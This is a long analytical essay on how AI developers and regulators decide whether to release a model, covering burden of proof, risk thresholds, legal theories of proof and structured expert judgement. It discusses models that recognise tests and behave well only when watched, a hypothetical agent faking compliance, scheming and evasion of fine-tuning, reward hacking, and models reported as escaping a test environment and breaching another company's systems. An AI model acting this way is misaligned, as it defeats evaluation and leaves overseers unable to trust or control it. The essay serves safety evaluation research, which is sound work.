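A developer that sets its own threshold has a conflict of interest. Suppose the loss ratio for society is 100, but the company would bear only a tenth of the damage from an unsafe release and all of the loss from a delay. Its own loss ratio would be 10, and it would prefer a threshold of 9% instead of 1%. Even a careful company would reach this result if it counted only its own losses. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung concluded that regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits on risk, although companies would have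 to set the first ones.

Whoever chooses the number should do so before the results come in, because someone who already knows that p is 3% can easily find reasons for a loss ratio of 30. For drug trials, Hogan Lovells advises companies to discuss a Bayesian protocol with the FDA before they start. An AI developer and a regulator could likewise agree on the definition of "unsafe", the prior and the threshold before either knows which choices would favour release.

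The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the threshold for release is 1%, and the tests have given little evidence either way. The developer can't release the model if it has to show that the model is safe, but it can if the government has to show that the model is dangerous.

Many AI safety advocates want developers to bear the burden of proof, as drug companies do. Critics object that this would amount to a ban, because nobody can prove a model safe. That depends on the standard of proof. With a 10% prior and a 1% threshold, the developer needs evidence that cuts the odds by a factor of 11. Two independent red-teaming campaigns of the informative kind described earlier would be more than enough. A threshold of one in a million would amount to a ban, at least with today's tests.

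By contrast, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

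If the government had to show that a model was more likely than not to be unsafe, it could block only models whose probability of being unsafe was above 50%. Under the release formula, that threshold is right if a needless delay is as bad as an unsafe release. American courts also use a stricter standard, "clear and convincing evidence", which the Stanford Encyclopedia puts at a probability of about 75% to 80%. That threshold would be right only if a needless delay were three to four times as bad as an unsafe release, which hardly anyone believes about catastrophic risks.

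The better defence of such a rule is that if blocking models were easier, officials might abuse that power or use it carelessly. That is a real concern, given the export controls that took two of Anthropic's models out of service earlier in 2026. But a court hearing could protect companies against arbitrary decisions whichever side had the burden of proof, so a judge could just as well ask whether the developer had met a published standard.

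Putting the burden of proof on the government also creates a practical problem, because the developer holds most of the evidence officials would need, including the model, the test results and the logs. Officials would also have to prove that the danger was imminent, which may be impossible for a model that nobody outside the company has used yet.

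## Arguments for judging the evidence as a whole

A release threshold is useful only if evaluators can turn the evidence into a probability without losing much information. Many legal scholars doubt that anyone can do this, for reasons they developed by thinking about trials.

### What a calculation leaves out

Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, started from a hypothetical murder case devised by Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, who supported calculating the probability of guilt. A woman has been stabbed to death. She had quarrelled violently with her boyfriend the night before, and the knife has a palm print like his, of a type found in one case in a thousand. Finkelstein and Fairley calculated that a juror who thought the boyfriend 25% likely to be guilty before hearing about the print should think him 99.7% likely to be guilty afterwards.

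The calculation left out some obvious possibilities, such as a killer who wore gloves, or a different killer who planted the boyfriend's knife to frame him. If a guilty man had a 10% chance of leaving no print, and there was a 10% chance that someone had framed an innocent one, the probability of guilt would be only 75%. Tribe suspected that two experts had missed the possibility of a frame-up because it was hard to fit into their formula. Factors that are easy to count crowd out the rest, so calculating with only some of the important factors may lead to more mistakes than not calculating at all.

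Evaluators can get a release decision wrong by overlooking the chance that a model recognises the test, just as an investigator can overlook a frame-up. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of being unsafe, and it passes a test that never fails a safe model and catches 99.9% of unsafe models that don't recognise it. Evaluators who ignore recognition will calculate a 0.03% chance that the model is unsafe. But if 10% of unsafe models recognise the test and behave well, the chance is 3.3%, nearly 100 times as high.

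This is a good reason to distrust an incomplete calculation, but a weaker reason not to calculate at all. Tribe measured the error by adding the missing possibilities to the same formula, and acknowledged in a footnote that this showed how useful mathematics can be for finding such errors. A juror who weighs everything by intuition can also forget the possibility of a frame-up, and then nobody can see where the reasoning went wrong. An evaluator who has no good estimate of test recognition should still enter a rough one, because leaving it out amounts to entering zero.

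Tribe's other main complaint was false precision. A juror may turn a vague suspicion into 0.33 or 0.43 purely by chance. Evaluators can partly address this by calculating with a range. If the prior probability that a model is unsafe lies between 10% and 20%, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.05, the posterior probability lies between about 0.6% and 1.2%. The vagueness doesn't affect the decision if the threshold is 5%, but it does if the threshold is 1%, because 1% falls within that range. Holistic judgement doesn't remove the vagueness either, though it may make people less likely to forget it.

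Mathematics can also impress people who don't understand it. At the 1899 trial of Alfred Dreyfus, a French officer accused of passing secrets to Germany, prosecution witnesses used probabilities to argue that he had written an incriminating document. Lawyers on both sides reportedly said they had not understood any of the mathematics, which experts later showed was nonsense, but the judges convicted him. A company board that receives a posterior probability from its safety team could likewise be swayed by a calculation it doesn't understand.

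Some of Tribe's objections don't apply to AI release decisions because a model has no presumption of innocence. Tribe valued that presumption partly as a public expression of respect for the accused, and argued that asking jurors for a probability of guilt partway through a trial would undermine it.

Tribe also limited the argument to trials. *Trial by Mathematics* accepts that a professional body with the skill and time to refine its methods could overcome the tendency to neglect what is hard to count. *Human Information Processing and Adjudication* criticises Tribe for wanting to exclude from court the kinds of models that scientists and engineers use routinely. If evaluators have enough time, they are much closer to engineers than to jurors.

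### When a high probability does not seem enough

Suppose a blue bus injures someone, and the only evidence of whose it was is that one company runs 80% of the blue buses in town. That 80% probability is well above the 50% that a civil case requires, yet most people feel that a court shouldn't make the company pay. Philosophers call cases like this proof paradoxes. The example is loosely based on a 1945 Massachusetts case, in which the court held that it was not enough for the mathematical chances to "somewhat favor" the plaintiff's claim.

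One explanation is that the evidence isn't about this accident. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that evidence should have a causal connection to the disputed event, as a witness's memory of the bus's number plate does. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher asked whether the evidence would have been different if the claim were false. Here it would not, because the company would run 80% of the buses whoever caused the accident. Others, including Sarah Moss, hold that a verdict requires knowledge, and nobody can know whose bus it was from market shares alone.

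The equivalent in AI would be a developer that has released 200 minor updates, one of which was unsafe. Based on that record, the next update has about a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, so under a 1% threshold the developer could release it without any tests.

If it is wrong to hold back a model because of what similar models have done, the reason isn't unfairness to the model. In *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, Ross argues that a criminal conviction signals to the community that it may blame and punish someone. That is a reason to be careful about convicting people because of what others like them have done, but a developer that holds back a model isn't blaming it for anything. Ross also thinks courts should not accept weaker evidence just because a type of offender often reoffends, since an acquittal is not a forecast of what the defendant will do next. A release decision, by contrast, is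 entirely about what will happen next. If two updates each have a 0.5% chance of causing the same harm, the public faces the same danger from both, whatever kind of evidence those figures are based on.

However, the developer may have a claim to fair treatment. A start-up could reasonably object if a regulator blocked its model only because other start-ups had released bad ones. The loss ratio includes the loss from a needless delay but not this kind of grievance.

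Tribe's own explanation of the bus case is more practical, and it applies well to AI. If market share were enough to win, plaintiffs would have no reason to look for better evidence, and the largest company would pay for every unexplained accident however carefully it drove. The lack of better evidence is also suspicious, because a plaintiff with a good case could probably have found a witness. Similarly, a developer that could rely on its record would have little reason to test, and a reviewer should ask why a developer hasn't tested. Tribe accepted that statistics might be enough if the plaintiff could explain why there was nothing else. A developer might have such an explanation for an urgent security fix, but is unlikely to have one for a routine release.

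Requiring knowledge would be much too strict. Nobody knows that a new model will be safe when millions of people use it, so a developer that followed the rule would release nothing. Ross instead requires rational belief in guilt, and thinks that how much evidence this takes depends on what is at stake. For example, a sensible person needs better evidence that a red-and-white mushroom is safe before eating it than before walking past it. That seems right, but evaluators still need the loss ratio to determine how much better the evidence must be.

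### Comparing whole explanations

In law, the best-developed alternative to thresholds is the relative plausibility theory of the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo. In their account, jurors compare complete explanations of everything they have heard, rather than adding up separate items of evidence. In a civil case, the plaintiff should win if the plaintiff's explanation is more plausible than the defendant's. In a criminal case, Allen thinks a juror should acquit if there is a plausible explanation in which the defendant is innocent. An explanation is more plausible if it is consistent and simple, fits what people already know, leaves few gaps and needs few unlikely assumptions. Because jurors judge each explanation as a whole, the theory also offers a way to avoid the conjunction problem.

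A hypothetical coding agent called Heron passes 300 exercises in which it could have finished sooner by breaking a rule. It may have passed because it is safe, or because it recognised the exercises and behaved well until they were over. Both explanations predict 300 passes, so another 300 would not help tell them apart. An evaluator who compares the explanations will look for findings that are more likely under one than the other.

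| Further investigation | What to expect if Heron is safe | What to expect if Heron recognises tests |
|---|---|---|
| Replay tasks from real work, which are hard to tell from actual use | Hardly any broken rules | Some broken rules |
| Read its reasoning when it keeps to the rules | Mostly about harm or the limits of the task | Sometimes about whether anyone is checking |
| Suppress its internal representation of being tested | Little change | More broken rules |

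If all three results match one column, the choice is fairly easy. Suppose instead that the replayed tasks go well and the reasoning looks good, but Heron breaks rules in 4% of exercises once researchers suppress its sense of being tested. Anyone who still thinks Heron is safe has to assume that the suppression damaged its judgement in general. Evaluators can check this by suppressing something unrelated and seeing whether Heron breaks rules just as often. The comparison therefore gives them a specific experiment to run, which a single posterior probability would not have done.

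Choosing the more plausible explanation would still be a bad rule for release because, as with Edward Cheng's rule, the rejected explanation could have a 30% chance of being true. Allen's criminal standard would work better. Under that standard, Heron could be released only if no plausible explanation remained on which it is unsafe. But the evaluators would then have to agree on how improbable an explanation must be to count as implausible, which is very close to setting a release threshold.

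Comparing explanations also fails when the true one isn't on the list, which philosophers call the problem of the bad lot. For example, Heron might have followed the rules only because breaking them was technically difficult in the exercises, as may have been true of GPT-5.5 in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that Heron is safe for the reason its developer gives, a 5% chance that it only appears safe because it recognises tests, and a 35% chance that the right explanation is one nobody has thought of. An evaluator who considers only the first two will conclude that Heron has about an 8% chance of being unsafe (5 out of 65). If Heron is unsafe in half of the remaining 35%, the true figure is 22.5%. An evaluator therefore needs to include a probability that Heron is unsafe for some other reason. A developer could roughly estimate this from how often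 its earlier models went wrong in ways that nobody had listed before release.

### Replies from the probabilists

Supporters of probability answer that they can compare whole explanations too. Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof*, points out that "the probabilistic standard" is a family of rules. A rule can apply to each claim separately or to a party's whole story, and it can use a fixed threshold or compare the two sides' stories. If the plaintiff's story has a probability of 40% and the defendant's has 20%, the plaintiff loses under a fixed threshold of 50% but wins under a comparative rule. The comparative rule for whole stories gives nearly the same verdicts as relative plausibility, because a theory under which jurors should prefer the less probable story would be hard to defend.

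Di Bello concludes that the two approaches depend on each other. Judging plausibility is easier in practice, and probability is the standard for checking whether those judgements are rational. Evaluators can sensibly combine them by using explanations to decide what to look for, then checking that their verdict doesn't imply impossible probabilities or a reckless level of risk.

Di Bello defends the fixed threshold against Allen and Pardo's objection that calculating the probability of one story requires jurors to consider every other way the world might have been. Di Bello replies that people leave out remote possibilities all the time. For example, people naturally say that some lottery ticket is certain to win, although a disaster could stop the draw. A court can likewise calculate probabilities using only the possibilities that the parties have left open.

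This works better in court than in a release decision. Opposing lawyers each have reason to raise any possibility that helps their side, but a developer may draw up the whole list itself. In Heron's case, leaving out the unlisted explanations reduced the figure from 22.5% to 8%. Evaluators can restrict the possibilities if they state what they have excluded, but they shouldn't compare the result with a threshold meant for the total risk.

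Dahlman (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*, raises a more basic problem, which is that people use "plausible" in at least twelve ways. Dahlman argues that each can be defined in terms of probability. The table applies five of these meanings to the claim "It is plausible that Heron recognises tests."

| Sense of "plausible" | What the claim about Heron would mean |
|---|---|
| Possible | The probability is above zero |
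| Eligible | The probability is clearly above zero but below 50% |
| Probable | The probability is above 50% but well short of certainty |
| Front-runner | No other explanation under consideration is as probable |
| Predictive | If Heron does recognise tests, the results are what one would expect |

In another sense the word just means "probable" and takes degrees, as in "very plausible". The remaining six add a warning, either that the judgement rests mainly on background knowledge or that new evidence could easily overturn it.

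If the probability that Heron recognises tests is 5%, the claim is true in the "possible" and "predictive" senses and false in the "probable" and "front-runner" senses. Two reviewers could sign a statement that there is no plausible way for Heron to be unsafe, even though one might mean a chance below 1% and the other a chance below 50%. Dahlman worries that courts that use "plausible" loosely will treat similar cases differently. A safety team that used it loosely could change its standard between models without noticing.

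Allen answers that plausibility can serve as an undefined basic idea. That may be tolerable for a theory of how juries work, but it isn't for a company that has to apply the same standard more than once. Still, Dahlman has shown only that each sense of the word can be defined in terms of probability. Those definitions don't help anyone work out the probability, and some contain vague terms of their own, such as "clearly above zero".

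Lazic argues that defenders of relative plausibility and defenders of probability theory have been answering different questions. If a machine receives the numbers 5, 6, 1, 8 and 3 and returns them in order, we can describe its task, which is sorting, or the procedure it uses to sort. Showing that one procedure is slow doesn't support the claim that the machine sorts. Likewise, relative plausibility describes a court's task, while probability theory describes a way to do it well. An objection to a particular probability calculation is therefore not evidence for relative plausibility as a rival theory.

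Lazic supports this with a result by the physicist Richard Cox. If judgements of plausibility are consistent in a few ways, such as not depending on the order in which someone considers the evidence, they must follow the rules of probability. The relative plausibility of two explanations is then their posterior odds. Within this framework, complexity should also count against an explanation, such as one in which six unconnected people committed a murder together.

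The argument resolves much of the theoretical dispute but almost none of the practical one. People's judgements may not meet Cox's conditions, and Lazic doesn't claim that they do. When a formula and an experienced reviewer disagree about a model, knowing that a perfectly consistent reviewer would have agreed with some formula doesn't help much. Which to trust depends on how accurate each has been. Also, the posterior odds of two explanations give the probability that a model is unsafe only if the two cover every possibility, which Lazic's method doesn't require.

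### How much evidence there is

Tribe noticed that an estimate of 50% might mean that a juror knows nothing, or that a long search has narrowed the suspects to two. The probability is the same in both cases, but they differ in the weight of evidence, which is how much relevant evidence someone has gathered, whichever way it points. (Some statisticians use the phrase differently, for the logarithm of the odds.) An estimate with little weight is more likely to change when new evidence arrives. Dahlman treats this as a second probability, the chance that further investigation would push the first one below the relevant threshold.

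Two models might each have a 0.8% chance of being unsafe. If the loss ratio is 100, the release threshold is just under 1%, so a simple threshold would allow the release of both. The first is an untested update, and its 0.8% comes only from the record of earlier updates. The second is a new kind of model that looked risky at first but has since done well in months of varied tests.

Suppose a test is available that 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones pass. The untested update has about an 11% chance of failing. A failure would raise its probability of being unsafe to 6.8%, and the company should then hold it back. A pass would lower that probability to 0.09%. If a needless delay counts as a loss of 1, releasing the update at once has an expected loss of 0.8, and testing it first reduces that to 0.18. The test is worth running if doing so adds a loss of less than about 0.62. The company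 should test the update but release the second model, which has already been through this test and others like it, because the company would learn very little from running it again.

The weight of evidence matters here because the company can still gather more. If no further test were possible, two equally trustworthy estimates of 0.8% would justify the same decision. But estimates based on little evidence are often less trustworthy, since they depend more on a prior that the developer may have chosen itself. Requiring a minimum amount of testing, in addition to a threshold, would guard against that and prevent the developer with 200 past updates from relying on its record alone.

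Lazic suggests including weight in the calculation by raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1, with lower powers for less complete evidence. Suppose a model starts with a 10% chance of being unsafe and the test results have a likelihood ratio of 0.01. Without this adjustment, the results lower the probability to 0.11%. With a power of one half, the ratio becomes 0.1 and the probability falls only to 1.1%, just over a 1% threshold.

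However, the same adjustment also weakens evidence that a model is unsafe. If a model hides a mistake and the likelihood ratio is 6, raising the ratio to the power of one half reduces it to about 2.4, and the probability that the model is unsafe rises only to 21% instead of 40%. A developer could then weaken the effect of a damaging result by not running other tests. If the developer has the burden of proof, it makes more sense to discount only the evidence in the model's favour. As Lazic admits, there is also no good method for choosing the power.

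### Checking that the decision-maker understands

Coherence is one sign of a plausible explanation, but an explanation can be coherent because its author left out the awkward facts. This is a growing problem for safety cases. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but may no longer be, now that companies work under great time pressure and AI can write convincing documents. They propose assessing that understanding directly.

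Under Barrett and colleagues' method, the decision-maker has to understand four things: the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be making rather than some other. Domain experts first write an account of why the available understanding is good enough. They check that the argument is coherent and rests on evidence, and that its simplifications are accurate enough for the purpose. They also compare it with outside knowledge and explain any surprises. Finally, they look for "pathological coherence", for example a case that makes sense only because someone drew the system's boundaries too narrowly or glossed over an expert's dissent.

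The decision-maker then writes a personal statement, which includes a list of what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on each item. They may rely on someone else's understanding if they explain why that trust is justified. Possible tests of their understanding include defending the case without help from AI, finding the flaw in a convincing but faulty AI-written argument, and predicting how the case would change if a piece of evidence turned out to be weaker. A decision-maker who feels uneasy has to investigate. If the unease remains, it becomes a defeater that must be addressed in the safety case. The process therefore formally includes the kind of soft evidence that Tribe expected people to neglect in favor of numbers.

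A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people. RobotCorp wanted to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write its software and hoped to rely on Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming. That case covered only severe harm from use inside Google. Reviewers had taken severe harm to mean more than $1 billion of damage, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team could not make a convincing case for deployment, so it changed the question to whether RobotCorp should invest in better controls and gather more evidence. A comparison with guidance on human insiders also showed that nobody had considered whether the agent might influence employees or help an outsider gain access.

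These results suggest that the method helps people find problems. When team members drafted the personal statements, they discovered gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to write. But the team didn't try its tests for decision-makers on anyone, so there is no evidence yet that people who pass them make better decisions.

The method also doesn't settle how much risk to accept. Two executives could understand a model equally well and still disagree about releasing it because one is more willing to take risks. A release threshold would expose that disagreement, and the personal statement would show whether either executive understood the number they were comparing with the threshold. In a large company, a chief executive might rely on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues don't say how the chief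 executive could show that trust in this chain is justified.

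## Experiments comparing formulas with expert judgement

Psychologists have compared the accuracy of formulas' and experts' predictions in well over a hundred studies, but nobody has compared formulas with experienced reviewers on release decisions.

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this research with his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared how well experts and simple formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. In the twenty or so studies then available, the formula nearly always did at least as well. By 1996 there were 136 studies, and Grove and Meehl came to the same conclusion in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

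*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour that compared formulas with expert judgement. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, their accuracy was similar. Switching from experts to a formula would therefore often have made little difference, and would seldom have made predictions much worse.

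The gap is wider in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of job applicants and students. It included only comparisons in which the experts had all the information the formula had, and in many cases they had more. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and later outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

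| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts' figure in the last row comes from only 161 students. A formula also looks better than it is when researchers test it on the data they used to build it. With the strictest correction for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not outperform the formulas on any.

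### Why formulas usually do better

Experts are good at collecting information but worse at combining it, partly because they give the same fact different weights in different cases. An interviewer may give great weight to one applicant's exam results and overlook the next applicant's. An evaluator could treat a jailbreak as disqualifying in March and as a minor flaw in June, when the launch date is closer.

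Kuncel and colleagues explain the loss with the lens model, a standard way to analyse judgement. If an expert has no insight beyond what the formula captures, the model reduces to:

expert's accuracy = best formula's accuracy × match × consistency

Match measures how closely the expert's usual weights agree with the best weights, and consistency measures how reliably the expert sticks to them. If both are 0.8 and the best formula has a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, the expert's judgements will have a correlation of 0.44 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.28, the same as the figure in the table.

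If someone works out the expert's usual weights from past decisions and applies them mechanically, consistency rises to 1 and the correlation rises to 0.35. Researchers have repeatedly found that a formula copied from an expert predicts better than the expert does. This would not happen if experts departed from their usual weights for good reasons, and researchers who have looked for insight in those departures have found little or none.

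### The broken leg

Meehl also described the main exception. Suppose a formula predicts very accurately whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, because the fact is decisive and too rare for the formula to include.

AI evaluation has produced important facts that a formula would have left out. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and breached another company's systems. A formula built from benchmark scores in early 2026 would have had no entry for such an event, but any sensible evaluator would have taken it into account.

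People too often think they have found a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions. It gets two wrong because of broken legs and 80% of the rest right, so about 78 are correct. A reviewer overrides 20 predictions, including those two, but chooses the other 18 no better than chance. The overrides correct about six mistakes and introduce about 14, so the number correct falls to about 70.

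In release decisions, the value of an override depends on whether it delays or permits a release. Suppose all 20 overrides hold back a model that the formula would have released, and only the two broken-leg cases are unsafe. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the 18 needless delays add 18 units of loss and the two correct ones prevent 200. An override that releases a model against the formula prevents one unit of loss if it is right and adds 100 if it is wrong. A company could reasonably let a single reviewer delay a release because of a fact the formula omits, while requiring much more before anyone releases a model that the formula would hold back.

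### Too few catastrophes to learn from

The hiring studies used records of how thousands of workers and students later performed. Researchers could fit a formula to some of these people and test it on others. No comparable record exists for catastrophic harm from AI. Even if a company had released 20 models without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of disaster per release would be about 14%. A company that holds a model back also never finds out what the model would have done after release.

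Kuncel and colleagues argue that an organisation with few cases can still use a formula, taking its weights from published research or asking several experts to set them in advance. They also point out that the exact weights matter little as long as each factor counts in the right direction. They know of no case in hiring where a factor switched from helpful to harmful.

The first part of this advice applies well to AI evaluation. Fixed weights would stop an evaluator from treating the same jailbreak differently in March and June, even if the weights had not been fitted to data. But it is less certain in AI than in hiring whether a given factor should raise or lower the score. Claude Opus 4.6 remarked less often than Opus 4.5 that it was being tested, but recognised tests more often, so a formula that treated fewer remarks as a good sign would have been consistently wrong.

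The case for formulas is stronger for everyday faults than for catastrophes. OpenAI's replay of real conversations produced predictions that the company could check against actual rates within weeks of release. An evaluator can fit a formula to that kind of record, find where it fails and correct it. For catastrophes, an organisation can at most improve the procedure people use to make judgements.

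### Rating each factor before reaching a verdict

In one such procedure, the mediating assessments protocol, the expert still gives an overall verdict but postpones it. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed the protocol for choices such as whether to buy a rival company, and describe it in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review).

The decision-makers first list a handful of factors that matter. For an AI model, these might be its dangerous abilities, the strength of its safeguards, how it behaves when working alone and the quality of the tests. Different people then rate each factor using only the evidence about that factor. They rate how strongly the evidence supports or weighs against going ahead, leaving aside how important the factor is. The board discusses the ratings one at a time, and nobody may comment on the overall decision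 until all the ratings are on display.

This order is meant to counter people's tendency to settle on a view early, interpret later facts to fit it and change it too slowly. A board that sees an impressive demonstration first may judge the safety results more leniently.

Kahneman tried structured scoring in the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit one overall rating, which predicted later success poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability. The simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the overall rating had. An intuitive judgement made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best. Later research also supports structured interviews. In a 2022 review, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated the correlation with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews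 and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

There is much less evidence for the full protocol. A venture capital firm that adopted it told the inventors that it saved time and had led to some distinctly better investments, but the inventors acknowledge that measuring its effects will take years.

In a release decision, ratings can't always offset one another the way a recruit's sociability can make up for poor punctuality. Good conduct in tests, for example, can't make up for safeguards that anyone can bypass. The protocol allows for this by assessing make-or-break factors first. A deal-breaking fact, such as accounting fraud, ends the discussion at once, so the procedure has a place for "broken legs", the rare decisive facts that justify overriding a formula.

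Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony recommend rating each case by comparing it with named earlier ones, because a word like "strong" means different things to different people. For example, a reviewer would say that a model's safeguards were better than those of four particular earlier models. This makes ratings more consistent, but a model can have better safeguards than every earlier model and still not be safe enough, so the board also needs an absolute standard.

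### Delphi panels

In the Delphi method, experts exchange reasons without meeting. Each expert anonymously gives an estimate and an explanation. A coordinator circulates a summary of the estimates and reasoning, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats for a few rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the rest. Exchanging reasons also shows whether two experts disagree or have only understood the question differently.

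Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the Delphi experiments in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate opinions in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures, and the typical laboratory version differed a good deal from what Delphi's inventors had in mind. The results support using some structured procedure more than they support Delphi in particular.

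### Weighting experts by their record

A Delphi panel usually gives every member's judgement equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

The analyst writes questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low, middle and high figure, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low one 5% of the time and above the high one 5% of the time. With 20 questions, about two answers should fall outside a good expert's ranges. An expert who misses ten is badly overconfident and gets almost no weight. Among experts whose ranges are accurate, those with narrower ranges get more weight because narrower ranges are more informative. The analyst then uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the question that matters.

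In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested performance weighting on 33 professional studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the results. On a measure that combined accuracy with narrowness, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33. The gain came from narrower ranges, which were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but contained the truth somewhat less reliably. This trade-off is awkward for anyone who mainly worries about a surprise at the dangerous end of the range.

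AI evaluators could easily write test questions for experts, such as how many hours red-teamers will need to break a new safeguard, or how often a certain fault will appear in the first month after release. The rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, which was far higher than OpenAI had predicted, would have made a good question. The answers would identify experts who were overconfident about things close to the release decision, but would be weaker evidence about who could estimate the chance of a disaster.

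### How far experts disagree about AI harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent Delphi study of AI risk. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming companies and governments carried on as they were, the average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

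The experts also considered a future with practical, cost-effective precautions. That lowered both of those figures to 12%, but no risk fell below 5%.

The paper gives a range of 16.9% to 26.4% around the first figure. This range describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual experts may be much further apart. When the experts named their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists.

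Other groups give far lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Much of the gap must come from definitions, since one of those tournaments counted an event as a catastrophe only if it caused 800 million deaths. But people also disagree when they answer the same question. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) put it at about 0.4%.

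Experts in AI disagree among themselves too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a survey in which roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Its own survey found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn them. Either way, the choice of experts for a panel strongly influences its estimate.

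The 21% covers everything that anyone might do with any AI system over five years, and none of these figures is the probability that a particular model is unsafe. To use expert estimates in a release decision, an evaluator would have to ask much narrower questions, such as how much one model would help a novice with one step of a cyberattack.

Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that a useful estimate needs someone who knows both the relevant field of harm and the state of AI, and that such people are very rare. Some thought that good general forecasters could match specialists on certain questions. It is still unknown whether they could do so when estimating how an AI ability affects one step of an attack.

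### A panel made of language models

If human experts are scarce and expensive, an evaluator might ask AI models instead. In the study that applied Assurance 2.0 to a cyber safety case, Barrett and colleagues built a Delphi panel from 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave the copies 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, received a summary of the others' answers and estimated again. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had varied less between rounds.

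The researchers tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had appeared after the model's training data ended and had since been resolved. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasters', meaning they more closely matched how often events happened. The humans had the advantage of forecasting just before each question closed, when they could draw on more than six months of later news.

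Calibration is only part of accuracy, though. If 40 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the events that will happen from those that won't. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the humans, which can improve calibration while making the forecasts less useful.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel to estimate the probability of eight defeaters in the cyber safety case. Seven of the estimates lay between 62% and 73%, including 67% that developers' incentives would discourage them from shutting a system down and 71% that cyber risks would outpace monitoring. The panel gave a 19% chance that models would scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation of each estimate was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

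The researchers count this stability as a strength, and it lets an outsider reproduce the number. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots, whatever roles they play, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than to 50. The weighting also seems mistaken, because a copy that repeats a wrong answer in every round gets more weight than one that changes its answer for a good reason, even though the rounds are meant to allow such changes. Cooke's method would have given more weight to copies that answered correctly.

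### Forecasting machines and rare events

AI forecasters have improved greatly since GPT-4o mini. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the teams may still differ, but a 20-point lead would be hard to miss.

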